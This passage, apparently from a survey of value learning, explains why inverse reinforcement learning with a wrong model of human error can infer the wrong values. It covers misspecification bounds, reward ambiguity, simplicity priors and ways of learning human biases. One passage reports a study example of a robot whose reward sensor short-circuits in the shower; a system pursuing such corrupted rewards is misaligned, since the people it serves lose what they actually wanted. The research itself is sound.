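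More recent work studies single errors in more depth. *More Than Irrational* estimates how quickly a simulated user forgets from fewer than 100 steps of a navigation task. Here too, the researchers decided beforehand which limit to look for.

A learner of this kind gives any explanation its designers left out a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however much the learner observes. The missing explanation may also predict almost the same behaviour as one they included. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who are perfectly patient but can forecast the future only roughly, so they sensibly adjust uncertain forecasts towards what is typical. If the uncertainty grows in proportion to the delay, the weight they give to a forecast d days ahead is 1/(1 + kd), the same curve as for temptation. These people would benefit from better forecasts rather than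 from a locked cupboard.

Some people may be neither naive nor sophisticated. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) model someone who underestimates their own undesirable motives and attributes the resulting behaviour to something else. Such a smoker blames each cigarette on a hard day at work, and after enough hard days can predict their smoking quite accurately. Heidhues and colleagues warn that existing tests can misclassify such a person as sophisticated. A learner that made the same mistake would expect the smoker to take precautions against temptation. If the smoker took none, the learner might conclude that they are content to smoke.

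## What a wrong model of human error costs

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this student in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show what happens when a learner attributes behaviour to the wrong error. The student misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

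A learner that allows only for random error assumes the student did roughly what they wanted, which suggests that the student likes losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. It could treat the late finish as a slip, but random slips are as likely in either direction, so the student might have meant to finish even later. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting looks for an immediate pleasure to explain the long nights, and may infer that the student enjoys writing through them. Shah and colleagues point out that a helper with this belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. The second learner accounts for a real human bias but does no better than the first, because that bias is the wrong one for this student.

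### Good predictions, wrong values

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans wrote that a learner can misread a person's actions, information and long-term plans. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, a program that labels actions in video has to decide whether the blow counts as a choice. A learner can also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting passwords likes resetting them.

Plans cause a deeper problem, because choosing the learner that predicts behaviour better can mean choosing the one that is wrong about what a person values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that understands the goal but wrongly expects the person to take two days off predicts only 98 correctly.

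Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right explanation should also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student revises. They reply that in practice it does not always do so. When they wrote, the most accurate language models treated a sentence as a chain of words. Linguists held that sentences have a tree structure, but models built on grammatical trees did worse. More complete records would help, but existing records tend to leave out the goal. For example, a website may log months of someone reading course notes but not the exam they are studying for.

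They also simulated a procrastinator who put off a tedious task until the last of nine days. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random error was very confident that the person didn't care about the task. When the person finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to random error, so its estimate of how much the person cared went back to about where it had started.

### Which errors a Boltzmann-rational learner tolerates

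Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in a learner's model of the person do no harm. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the person can reach every state, and that the learner has enough data to know the person's whole policy. The learner then chooses a reward function that would produce this policy under its own model of human error. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

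Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann-rationality and is right about the environment and the discount rate. It is then certain to meet the weaker standard if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other in every state. As long as both conditions hold, the errors can follow any pattern. The smoker who wants to quit but smokes on 90 days out of 100 breaks the second condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A smoker who gave in on 40 days would satisfy that condition, even though temptation is not random.

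The stronger standard allows only one mistake, a wrong value of β. Suppose a café customer likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, but the juice is next to the till. The customer orders tea 60% of the time, juice 25% and coffee 15%. The learner correctly infers that tea is best but ranks juice above coffee, so when the tea runs out it will order the wrong drink. A wrong β can't cause this ranking error because it scales all the differences in value by the same factor. However, the theorem requires one β for all of a person's choices. Someone who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly at night can meet the weaker standard but not the stronger one.

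Other error models are less robust to being wrong. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee under either standard if that assumption is wrong in any way. Under the stronger standard, a later version of maximum entropy IRL keeps its guarantee only if its sole mistake is the weight it gives to randomness.

### How far off the values can be

These results treat a reward function as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate also found that, under nearly every error model, a learner with the wrong discount rate or the wrong idea of how actions lead to outcomes has no guarantee of inferring the right reward function. They expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

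Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that in the worst case even a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the learned rewards. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5, which roughly means they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount rate, there are true reward functions for which the learned one can be about 0.5 away. The same holds for errors about how the environment works.

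Suppose a person can have a reward of 90 today or 101 tomorrow, and multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.9. Waiting is worth 90.9 to them, so they prefer it by a margin of 0.9. The learner knows that today's reward is 90 and correctly infers the margin from the person's choices, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.92. It therefore calculates tomorrow's reward as 90.9/0.92, or about 98.8. As long as it keeps using 0.92, the two errors cancel and it gives good advice about this choice. But if a helper uses the learned rewards with the person's real discount factor, tomorrow's reward seems worth only 88.9, and the helper recommends taking the 90 today. If the rewards are 900 and 1,001, the advice is wrong even with an assumed factor of 0.901. A tiny error can therefore reverse a preference when the rewards are large compared with the gap between their discounted values.

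Skalse and Abate also prove that people with nearly opposite values can behave almost identically. With β = 1, a customer who values tea at 10.01 and coffee at 10 orders tea 50.25% of the time, and one with the two values swapped orders it 49.75% of the time. Anything that shifts orders by one percentage point, such as the position of the menu, could make the learner confuse the two. Neither customer would lose more than 0.01 by getting the wrong drink. But if β is really 0.01, the same 50.25% comes from someone who chooses almost at random and values tea a full unit more than coffee, so the wrong drink would lose them a full unit.

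These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. They don't establish how often such pairs occur. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad pairs. For example, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount rate has no effect on which policy is best. But the restriction only helps if the person's real values satisfy it.

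### When the damage stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also start with a worst case, in which actions vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any error model and any set of observations, they construct a person who differs from the model as little as one likes and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones observed. The learner's squared error about this person's values is still more than half of the largest error possible.

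In their example, a number θ between 0 and 1 describes the person's taste, and a low θ means they prefer low settings of the dial. The learner sees one setting, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person has a quirk that makes settings in a tiny range around 1 a billion times more likely than they would be from taste alone. If the range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the setting the learner observes. The person would also almost never choose a setting in such a narrow range, so the observation is not representative.

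Their positive result needs two assumptions. First, only one value of θ fits the data best. Second, the probabilities of actions are *strongly log-concave* in θ, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again. If raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further shouldn't bring the vanilla back. Under these assumptions

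average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

where c measures how sharply the fit gets worse away from the best θ, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

For the tea drinker, θ can be the gap in value between tea and coffee. Suppose the true gap is 1, and the model predicts that the customer orders tea 73% of the time, but the customer actually orders it 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.013. If the customer and the model both choose tea between 10% and 90% of the time for every gap the learner considers, c is at least 0.09, and the bound on the error in the gap is 0.53. The learner's actual error is 0.39.

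The second assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also derive bounds for particular biases, but these can be too loose to be of any use. For example, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula allows a divergence of 500.

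In their experiments, the errors were much smaller than that. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred values. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour, its estimate of where the pad was steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to estimate, and every change brought the model closer to how the players really behaved. Researchers who don't know how people really behave may fix one bias in the model and introduce another.

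The two groups also disagree about what counts as a small error. Hong and colleagues measure how far the estimate of θ is from the true number. In the example with the two rewards, the learner estimated 98.8 instead of 101, a small error by this measure but large enough to reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate criticise the measure for this reason, and add that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well. For a machine that will act on the learned values, the ranking matters more than the distance. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that anyone relying on their bound when its assumptions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

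### Errors that reveal what people want

If the learner has the right model of human error, people's mistakes can even help it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control.

In one case, a person walks on ice near a hole, with one reward above and another below. One reward is worth 4 and the other 1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. This version is simplified and uses invented numbers. A person who steps directly towards a reward has a 90% chance of reaching it and a 10% chance of ending in the hole, which carries a penalty of 10. Walking around the hole leads safely to the better reward, but the delay reduces its value to 3.5. A rational person compares 3.5 with 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 and walks around. They do this whichever reward is better, so the learner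 can't infer from their first step which one it is.

An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. In the model, the optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ωv), where v is the outcome's value, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Chan and colleagues set ω to 3.16, which makes the hole seem practically impossible to the optimist. The direct step now looks worth 4, so the optimist goes up if the better reward is above and down if it is below. A learner that knows about the optimism can identify the better reward from one step.

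A driving simulation gave a similar result. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, while some who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake the car in front. The learner typically assigned the true preferences a probability of about 50% after observing the short-sighted drivers, but only 25% after observing the others, which is no better than guessing among the four possibilities. In small random environments, the learner learned more from seven of the eight kinds of irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, although Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative strength.

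The benefit can disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their only errors were random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. If a short-sighted walker takes a small nearby reward, for example, such a learner may infer that the large distant one isn't worth much more. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed random error. The people were simulated, so the researchers knew their true values and biases, which nobody knows for a real person.

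### Demonstrators who are slightly mistaken

A bound from November 2026 covers people who are only a little wrong. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task, so that it needs fewer demonstrations. They assume that the person's behaviour in every environment fits some reward function close to the true one. Up to constant factors, the value lost by acting on the learned rewards is then at most

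an estimation error that shrinks with more demonstrations + ε

where ε is the most value that the person's own mistakes lose in any of the environments. More demonstrations don't reduce ε.

In this setting, even a mistake about how randomly the person chooses causes a loss, because some randomness counts as valuable in itself, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. The bound on the loss ε grows with the square of the mistake, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

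The guarantee is therefore that the machine will do roughly as well as the person who taught it. That may be enough for a robot learning from a skilled operator, but it offers little to the smoker, who wants help doing better. The smoker probably doesn't meet the assumption either, since the rewards that best fit the smoking are the opposite of the smoker's true rewards.

### Which errors are harmless

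How much a mistake in the error model matters depends on what the learner gets wrong:

| What the learner gets wrong | What happens to the learned values |
|---|---|
| How random the person's choices are overall | The ranking is right, but the sizes of the gaps are wrong |
| The pattern of errors, when the best action is still the most common | The best policy is right, but the ranking of the others may be wrong |
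| A bias that makes a worse action the most common | The best policy can be wrong, and more data doesn't help |
| The discount rate or how the environment works | No general guarantee, however small the error, though small errors did little damage in simple simulations |
| The strength of a bias, when the kind is right | In many simulations, still better than assuming random error |

Even the first mistake is harmless only while the machine serves one person and just has to rank that person's options. If two customers want different drinks and the machine can make only one, it has to compare how strong their preferences are, and a wrong β for either customer can change which drink it makes.

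The second row depends on people choosing the best action most often. The learner can't check this by watching them, because it would already have to know which action is best for them.

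## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person values

More data and computing power may not be enough for a learner to tell which of a person's actions are best for them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an *easy goal inference problem* in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

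For the smoker, the table records what they do in every shop, at every price and on every kind of evening. It also records their answer to every question anyone could ask, so it shows them saying "I want to quit" and then smoking a cigarette. With all this data, Christiano still considers the problem of inferring what a person values wide open, and expects it to stay hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

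With the table alone, the learner can only copy the person. To do better than the smoker, it needs an error model to determine which entries to keep and which to discard, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help here because the predictions are already perfect. Simple error models can work for route choice, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

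### Ambiguities with a known planner

Even a learner with the right error model usually finds several reward functions that fit. *Unidentifiability* means that several answers fit all possible data equally well, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that it can persist with infinite data. Some of it is harmless because the reward functions differ only in their units, like amounts in cents and dollars. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a person who chooses perfectly would behave the same way with either set.

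A reward function that gives every state the same value also fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good. Amin and Singh don't require the learner to detect such indifference. An indifferent person could happen to act exactly like someone with strong preferences, so a learner that always recognised indifference would misjudge the person with preferences.

More serious ambiguity arises when the learner sees only one environment. A person who walks past the shop may dislike cigarettes or only their price. Seeing the same person where cigarettes are free would help the learner tell which. Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can choose how actions lead to outcomes, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the rewards of someone who chooses perfectly, apart from the units.

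Kang describes a further ambiguity, *reward shaping*, which affects Boltzmann-rational people too. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s, and change the rewards to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The person receives Φ in a state but has already paid for it on the way in, so the changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, with a known environment and discount factor, this is essentially the only ambiguity left.

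For the smoker who wants to quit, let Φ be 3 at home with a pack and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting over a single evening:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk past the shop | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a pack | −1 | −4 |
| Smoke at home | −3 | 0 |
| Leave the pack alone | 0 | +3 |

Buying and smoking a pack adds up to −4 in both columns, and buying one and leaving it unopened adds up to −1. The ambiguity is harmless until the machine can do something the person couldn't, such as put a pack in the house without a purchase. By the shaped rewards, that pack is worth 3 to anyone who leaves it unopened, while by the original rewards it is worth nothing at best.

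Rawat and Rust list this kind of ambiguity among the basic problems that economics and IRL share. Economists usually deal with it by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's study of bus engines, for example, the model included the cost of a replacement engine from the start. If walking past the shop and leaving the pack alone are both assigned a reward of 0, the shaped rewards in the table are ruled out. All these remedies require the learner to know the planner.

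### Four explanations of one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a learner that doesn't know the planner. They assume that it knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, so it has nothing more to learn from observation. The learner then looks for a *compatible* pair, meaning a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to quit, wanting to smoke, or wanting something unrelated, such as to count blades of grass.

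Armstrong and Mindermann also construct some particularly simple pairs. Applied to the smoker, they give the first three rows of this table, and the last row is the explanation most people would find reasonable:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for leaving the pack | How rewards lead to action | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A creature of routine | 0 | 0 | They have no effect | Anything, since nothing matters |
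| A perfect pursuer of smoking | +1 | 0 | The person takes the highest reward | Supply cigarettes |
| A perfect avoider of what they value | −1 | 0 | The person takes the lowest reward | Prevent smoking |
| A tempted person who values health | −3 | 0 | The person gives in when cigarettes are within reach | Keep cigarettes out of reach |

The explanations in the last two rows seem to lead to similar help, but each has to account for everything the smoker does. If the smoker phones the grandchildren every Sunday, then a smoker who is a perfect avoider must dislike those calls too, and a helper that believed this would stop them.

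Choices can also look random because a person cannot rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between time with colleagues and a longer life, who may pick one today and the other tomorrow. This person is fully rational, but their behaviour resembles that of someone who makes random errors at a rate that varies from one pair of options to the next.

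All four explanations of the smoker give the observed behaviour the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) analyses the simplest case, in which two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions. If a learner chooses the correct action for the first world with probability q, it is right in that world with probability q and in the second with probability at most 1 − q. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are.

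This is a claim about the worst case, and a good prior can improve average accuracy. A learner that used the survey of American smokers to assume that all of them wanted to quit would be right about 68% of them. Watching the others smoke wouldn't correct its mistake about them.

### How much a helper can lose

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a similar problem, in which a machine sees rewards that may be false. In their example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower and produces the highest possible reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it cannot tell whether the shower reading or the cake reading is the false one.

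"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true rewards and any form of corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people by treating the planner as the source of corruption. The machine needs to observe ideal behaviour, but it observes behaviour that the person's planner may have distorted in any way.

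The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose a helper decides on each of 100 evenings whether to supply cigarettes, and each right decision is worth 1 point. If it supplies them on k evenings, it loses k points if the smoker wants to quit and 100 − k if the smoker is happy to smoke. The larger of these losses is always at least 50, half of what the worst possible helper would lose. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss is to supply cigarettes on exactly half the evenings, which serves neither smoker well.

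The bound doesn't show that a real machine would do this badly. Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, what the machine sees has no connection with the truth. They treat the result as a reason to state precisely how what the machine sees is related to the truth.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

The obvious remedy to try is a preference for simple explanations, often called Occam's razor. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but most people expect 10 because "add 2 each time" is the simplest rule. Similarly, the idea that a person plans while ignoring all rewards, or seeking out the worst ones, seems more contrived than the idea that they gave in to temptation, so a learner that preferred simple explanations might be expected to reject it.

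Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. In the usual form of the preference for simpler explanations, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability.

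The contrived explanations turn out to be very short by this measure, for two reasons. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since running its planner on its reward function produces π. Once a program can produce the policy, it takes very little more code to turn it into a contrived pair. For the creature of routine, the extra code is "do this whatever the rewards are". For the perfect pursuer, it is "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". So

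K(contrived pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is the complexity and c is a small allowance for the extra code. If the shortest program for the smoker's whole policy had a billion bits, the contrived explanations might add a hundred or so. The reasonable explanation can't be more than c bits shorter than the contrived ones, but it can be much longer.

The second result is about the tempted smoker's mirror image. For any planner p, define a planner −p that reverses the rewards before passing them to p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the reversed rewards makes the two minus signs cancel:

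−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The opposite explanation is that the person values each cigarette at +3 and has a planner that reverses the sign of every value before giving in to temptation. This person would behave exactly like the tempted smoker who values health. The two explanations are also about equally complex, because a program that picks the lowest score instead of the highest, or stores +3 instead of −3, is usually almost the same length. A helper that chose the wrong explanation would do the opposite of what the smoker wants in every situation.

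Explanations that are "about equally" simple can still differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, an explanation 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. The theorem limits the difference in length to c but doesn't determine which explanation is shorter, so in some programming languages the prior might favour the right one. That would be luck, because the length of a minus sign has nothing to do with whether the smoker values health.

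### What is proved and what is argued

The steps of the argument differ in how firmly they are established:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any policy | Proved |
| Without assumptions about the planner, every policy risks half the largest possible regret | Proved |
| Contrived explanations are among the simplest | Proved for languages in which a few basic operations are short |
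| Reversed values are about as simple as the originals | Proved for the same languages |
| The reasonable explanation is not among the simplest | Conjectured |

Armstrong and Mindermann label the last claim Conjecture 9 and support it with informal arguments. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers. An explanation that treats this as a bias must also specify its strength and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The contrived explanations contain no such details, because the perfect pursuer never makes a mistake and the perfect avoider always makes the worst one.

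Armstrong and Mindermann add that the policy doesn't seem to fix these details, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for separating values from mistakes, without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not a proof.

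This reasoning has a gap. The reasonable explanation may be very complicated, but so is a human policy, and only their relative complexity matters. Suppose the shortest way to generate the smoker's behaviour is to simulate a person who values health and gives in to temptation. The contrived explanations would then have to contain that simulation plus some extra code, so the reasonable one would be slightly shorter. The main reply is that a reasonable explanation includes information that the behaviour lacks. It has to classify paying more because of a random number as a mistake and paying more for better chocolate as a preference. If no short program can derive that classification from the policy, the reasonable explanation must be longer than the contrived ones. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

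Reviewers of an earlier draft noticed the same weak point. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. This reviewer saw little new in the regret bound and considered the simplicity result the main contribution. Another objected that the paper included no human subjects and that existing methods perform well even though they may not recover the true rewards.

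That last objection is fair if the goal is to match people's performance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine that only imitates people can use inaccurate rewards as long as they help it imitate well. But a machine that is supposed to find out what people want needs the rewards themselves to be accurate.

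A broader objection is that the same argument would undermine physics. One could describe the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event, and physicists still do well by preferring simple theories. However, physicists mainly need predictions, including predictions about experiments nobody has run, and two theories that agree on all of them are equally useful. The learner can already predict everything the smoker will do and still has to choose between reward functions. Two minus signs that cancel do no harm in a physical theory, but a helper uses the reward function without the planner, so a minus sign in the reward function is no longer cancelled.

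### Other ways of ruling out bad explanations

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure it. One could design a language in which the single character "0" means "a tempted person who values health" and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Such a language would help only because its designer already knew the answer and had built it in. Switching between any two languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the pair and can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages in which a few operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing both, take little code. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an unsolved problem.

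One could also penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The perfect pursuer looks inefficient because comparing rewards means running the whole policy once for each available action. But the creature of routine needs only one run, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut for the perfect pursuer too. If the planner can read the reward function's code, it can find the policy there and run it just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards doesn't help either, because each contrived pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex excludes those pairs, but not a combination that uses one pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

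People often read one another successfully, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorems still apply to people, who must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A friend who sees the smoker throw away a full pack on Monday and buy another on Tuesday takes it for granted that throwing the cigarettes away expresses a value and that buying more is a lapse. These judgements feel simple for the same reason that social skills do, and both are very hard to write as a program. People's success suggests that workable assumptions exist, but their agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are right, since everyone could share the same mistake.

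Perhaps biology could supply the assumptions. Many apparent biases may be good strategies for a brain with limited computing power in the environments where people evolved, and the learner could use this to judge which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea extremely difficult to apply, and object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for. Christiano similarly thinks that if there is any principled answer to what the human brain optimises, it is most likely something like reproductive success, and a machine that promoted this would not be serving what people want.

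Research on limited attention has produced more precise results. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people decide how closely to attend based on the cost of attention. In its simplest case, with no hidden differences in taste, an economist can infer that cost and part of people's values from their choices, without knowing what they believed beforehand. Inferring the rest of their values is much harder without some knowledge of those beliefs. Once the economist knows all the values, the beliefs, even mistaken ones, can also be inferred from the choices. These results depend on the assumption that people depart from ideal choice because attention is costly. Under that assumption, a smoker who knows the risks and thinks about them with every cigarette would appear to value smoking.

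The simplest theory of behaviour may not contain values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people act by completing patterns they have learned from the society around them, and that behaving rationally is one of those patterns. Theories of rational choice need a mechanism for maximising value and a separate account of what people value in each context. The paper claims that its theory explains the same behaviour and more with fewer assumptions, so Occam's razor favours it. If that is right, a learner that looked for the simplest explanation would end up with something close to the creature of routine. Christiano likewise suspects that cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what people want is poorly defined than to answer it.

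### What the learner has to assume

A more intelligent learner can predict people better, learn from less data and consider more explanations, but none of this helps it choose between explanations that make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that current methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot find a reasonable reward function for a person "no matter how powerful they become". They see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no set of facts about the world implies what ought to be.

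The learner also needs *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what counts as a person's values or as a mistake. It cannot deduce these from observation. The methods in the earlier sections all contain some. In the Boltzmann-rational model, people usually choose what is better for them, and in Evans and colleagues' model, a preference for immediate rewards is a bias rather than a value. By examining the process that produces a decision, the learner could distinguish between some explanations that fit the same behaviour, but it would still have to assume what the parts of that process mean.

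Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards could let a learner infer the rest from enough data. Their theorems don't establish how many assumptions it would need.

One assumption by the designers might largely settle what a machine concludes about the smoker's values. Suppose they decide that plans people make calmly in advance express their values better than choices they make with a cigarette in reach. The machine would then treat the smoker's resolution at breakfast as evidence of a wish to quit, and the cigarette at nine in the evening as a lapse. Other designers might count only what people finally do, and their machine would buy the cigarettes. Both machines could predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly, so neither would ever observe evidence that its assumption was wrong.

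## Learning how people err from cases where their goals are known

A driving instructor asks a pupil to park between two cars, and the pupil hits the kerb. The instructor knows what the pupil was trying to do, so the mistake shows how this pupil errs, perhaps by turning the wheel too late. When the same pupil later drifts towards a kerb for no obvious reason, the instructor can allow for late steering before guessing where they meant to go. Several groups of researchers have applied this idea to value learning by watching people on tasks with known goals, learning how they fall short, and using the result to interpret behaviour whose goal is unknown.

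### Measuring one kind of error

The simplest error to measure is how randomly a person chooses, which the Boltzmann-rational model represents with β. From ordinary choices, a learner can infer only the product of β and the gap in value between the options, but if it knows the gap, it can calculate β. For example, if a player knows that one route in a game is worth exactly one point more than another and picks the better route 80% of the time, their β is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the same person chooses tea over coffee on 80% of mornings, the learner can conclude that tea is worth one point more to them.

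Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tried this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Seven people worked with five sets of known rewards on a grid of coloured squares. For each set, the researchers estimated β from the other four and then inferred the fifth as if they didn't know it. When people had to steer with slippery controls, the fitted β gave better results than the usual default of 1. When they only had to pick the better of two routes, they made few mistakes and fitting β made little difference.

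Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks the one of two options that is worth one point less, a learner with β = 1 assigns that choice a 27% probability under the true rewards. A learner with β = 5 assigns it 0.7%, so a single mistake almost makes it reject the true rewards.

Even if the learner measures β perfectly, it will still infer that the smoker wants to smoke, so it needs a more detailed description of the error.

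In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used known goals to measure false beliefs. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers knew which of nine landing sites each player was aiming for. Their program searched for a version of the game's physics in which the player's actions would have been close to ideal. The physics it found were slower than the real game's, which is consistent with the players' habit of acting as if gravity were weaker.

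The program then used these beliefs to help the players. Each time a player pressed a button, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the real action that came closest to that result. It didn't need to know the landing site. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

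One known goal would not have been enough. If a player always heads for the same site, every button press is consistent with the player believing that all buttons lead there. Using several sites rules out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues note that their method can in principle work without any known goals, but that in practice this usually makes the player's beliefs too hard to learn.

### Learning the whole planner

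Both of these methods require choosing in advance which kind of error to measure. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without specifying its biases beforehand. They assume that a person plans in the same way on sufficiently similar tasks. Because this isn't enough by itself, they also assume either that the learner knows the person's goals on some of the tasks or that the person's behaviour is close to optimal.

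They represent the planner with a *value iteration network*. Value iteration is a standard way to find the best route through a grid. It calculates the value of each square from the values of the squares next to it, and repeats this until the effect of a distant reward has spread across the grid. The network's layers perform similar steps, but with adjustable numbers in place of fixed rules, so different settings can produce short-sighted or overconfident behaviour. The network is *differentiable*, which means the learner can calculate how a small change in the settings or the rewards would alter the predicted behaviour.

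When the person's goals are known for some tasks, training has two stages. The learner first holds the known rewards fixed and adjusts the planner until its predictions match what the person did. It then holds the planner fixed and adjusts the rewards on the remaining tasks until the predictions match the person's behaviour there too.

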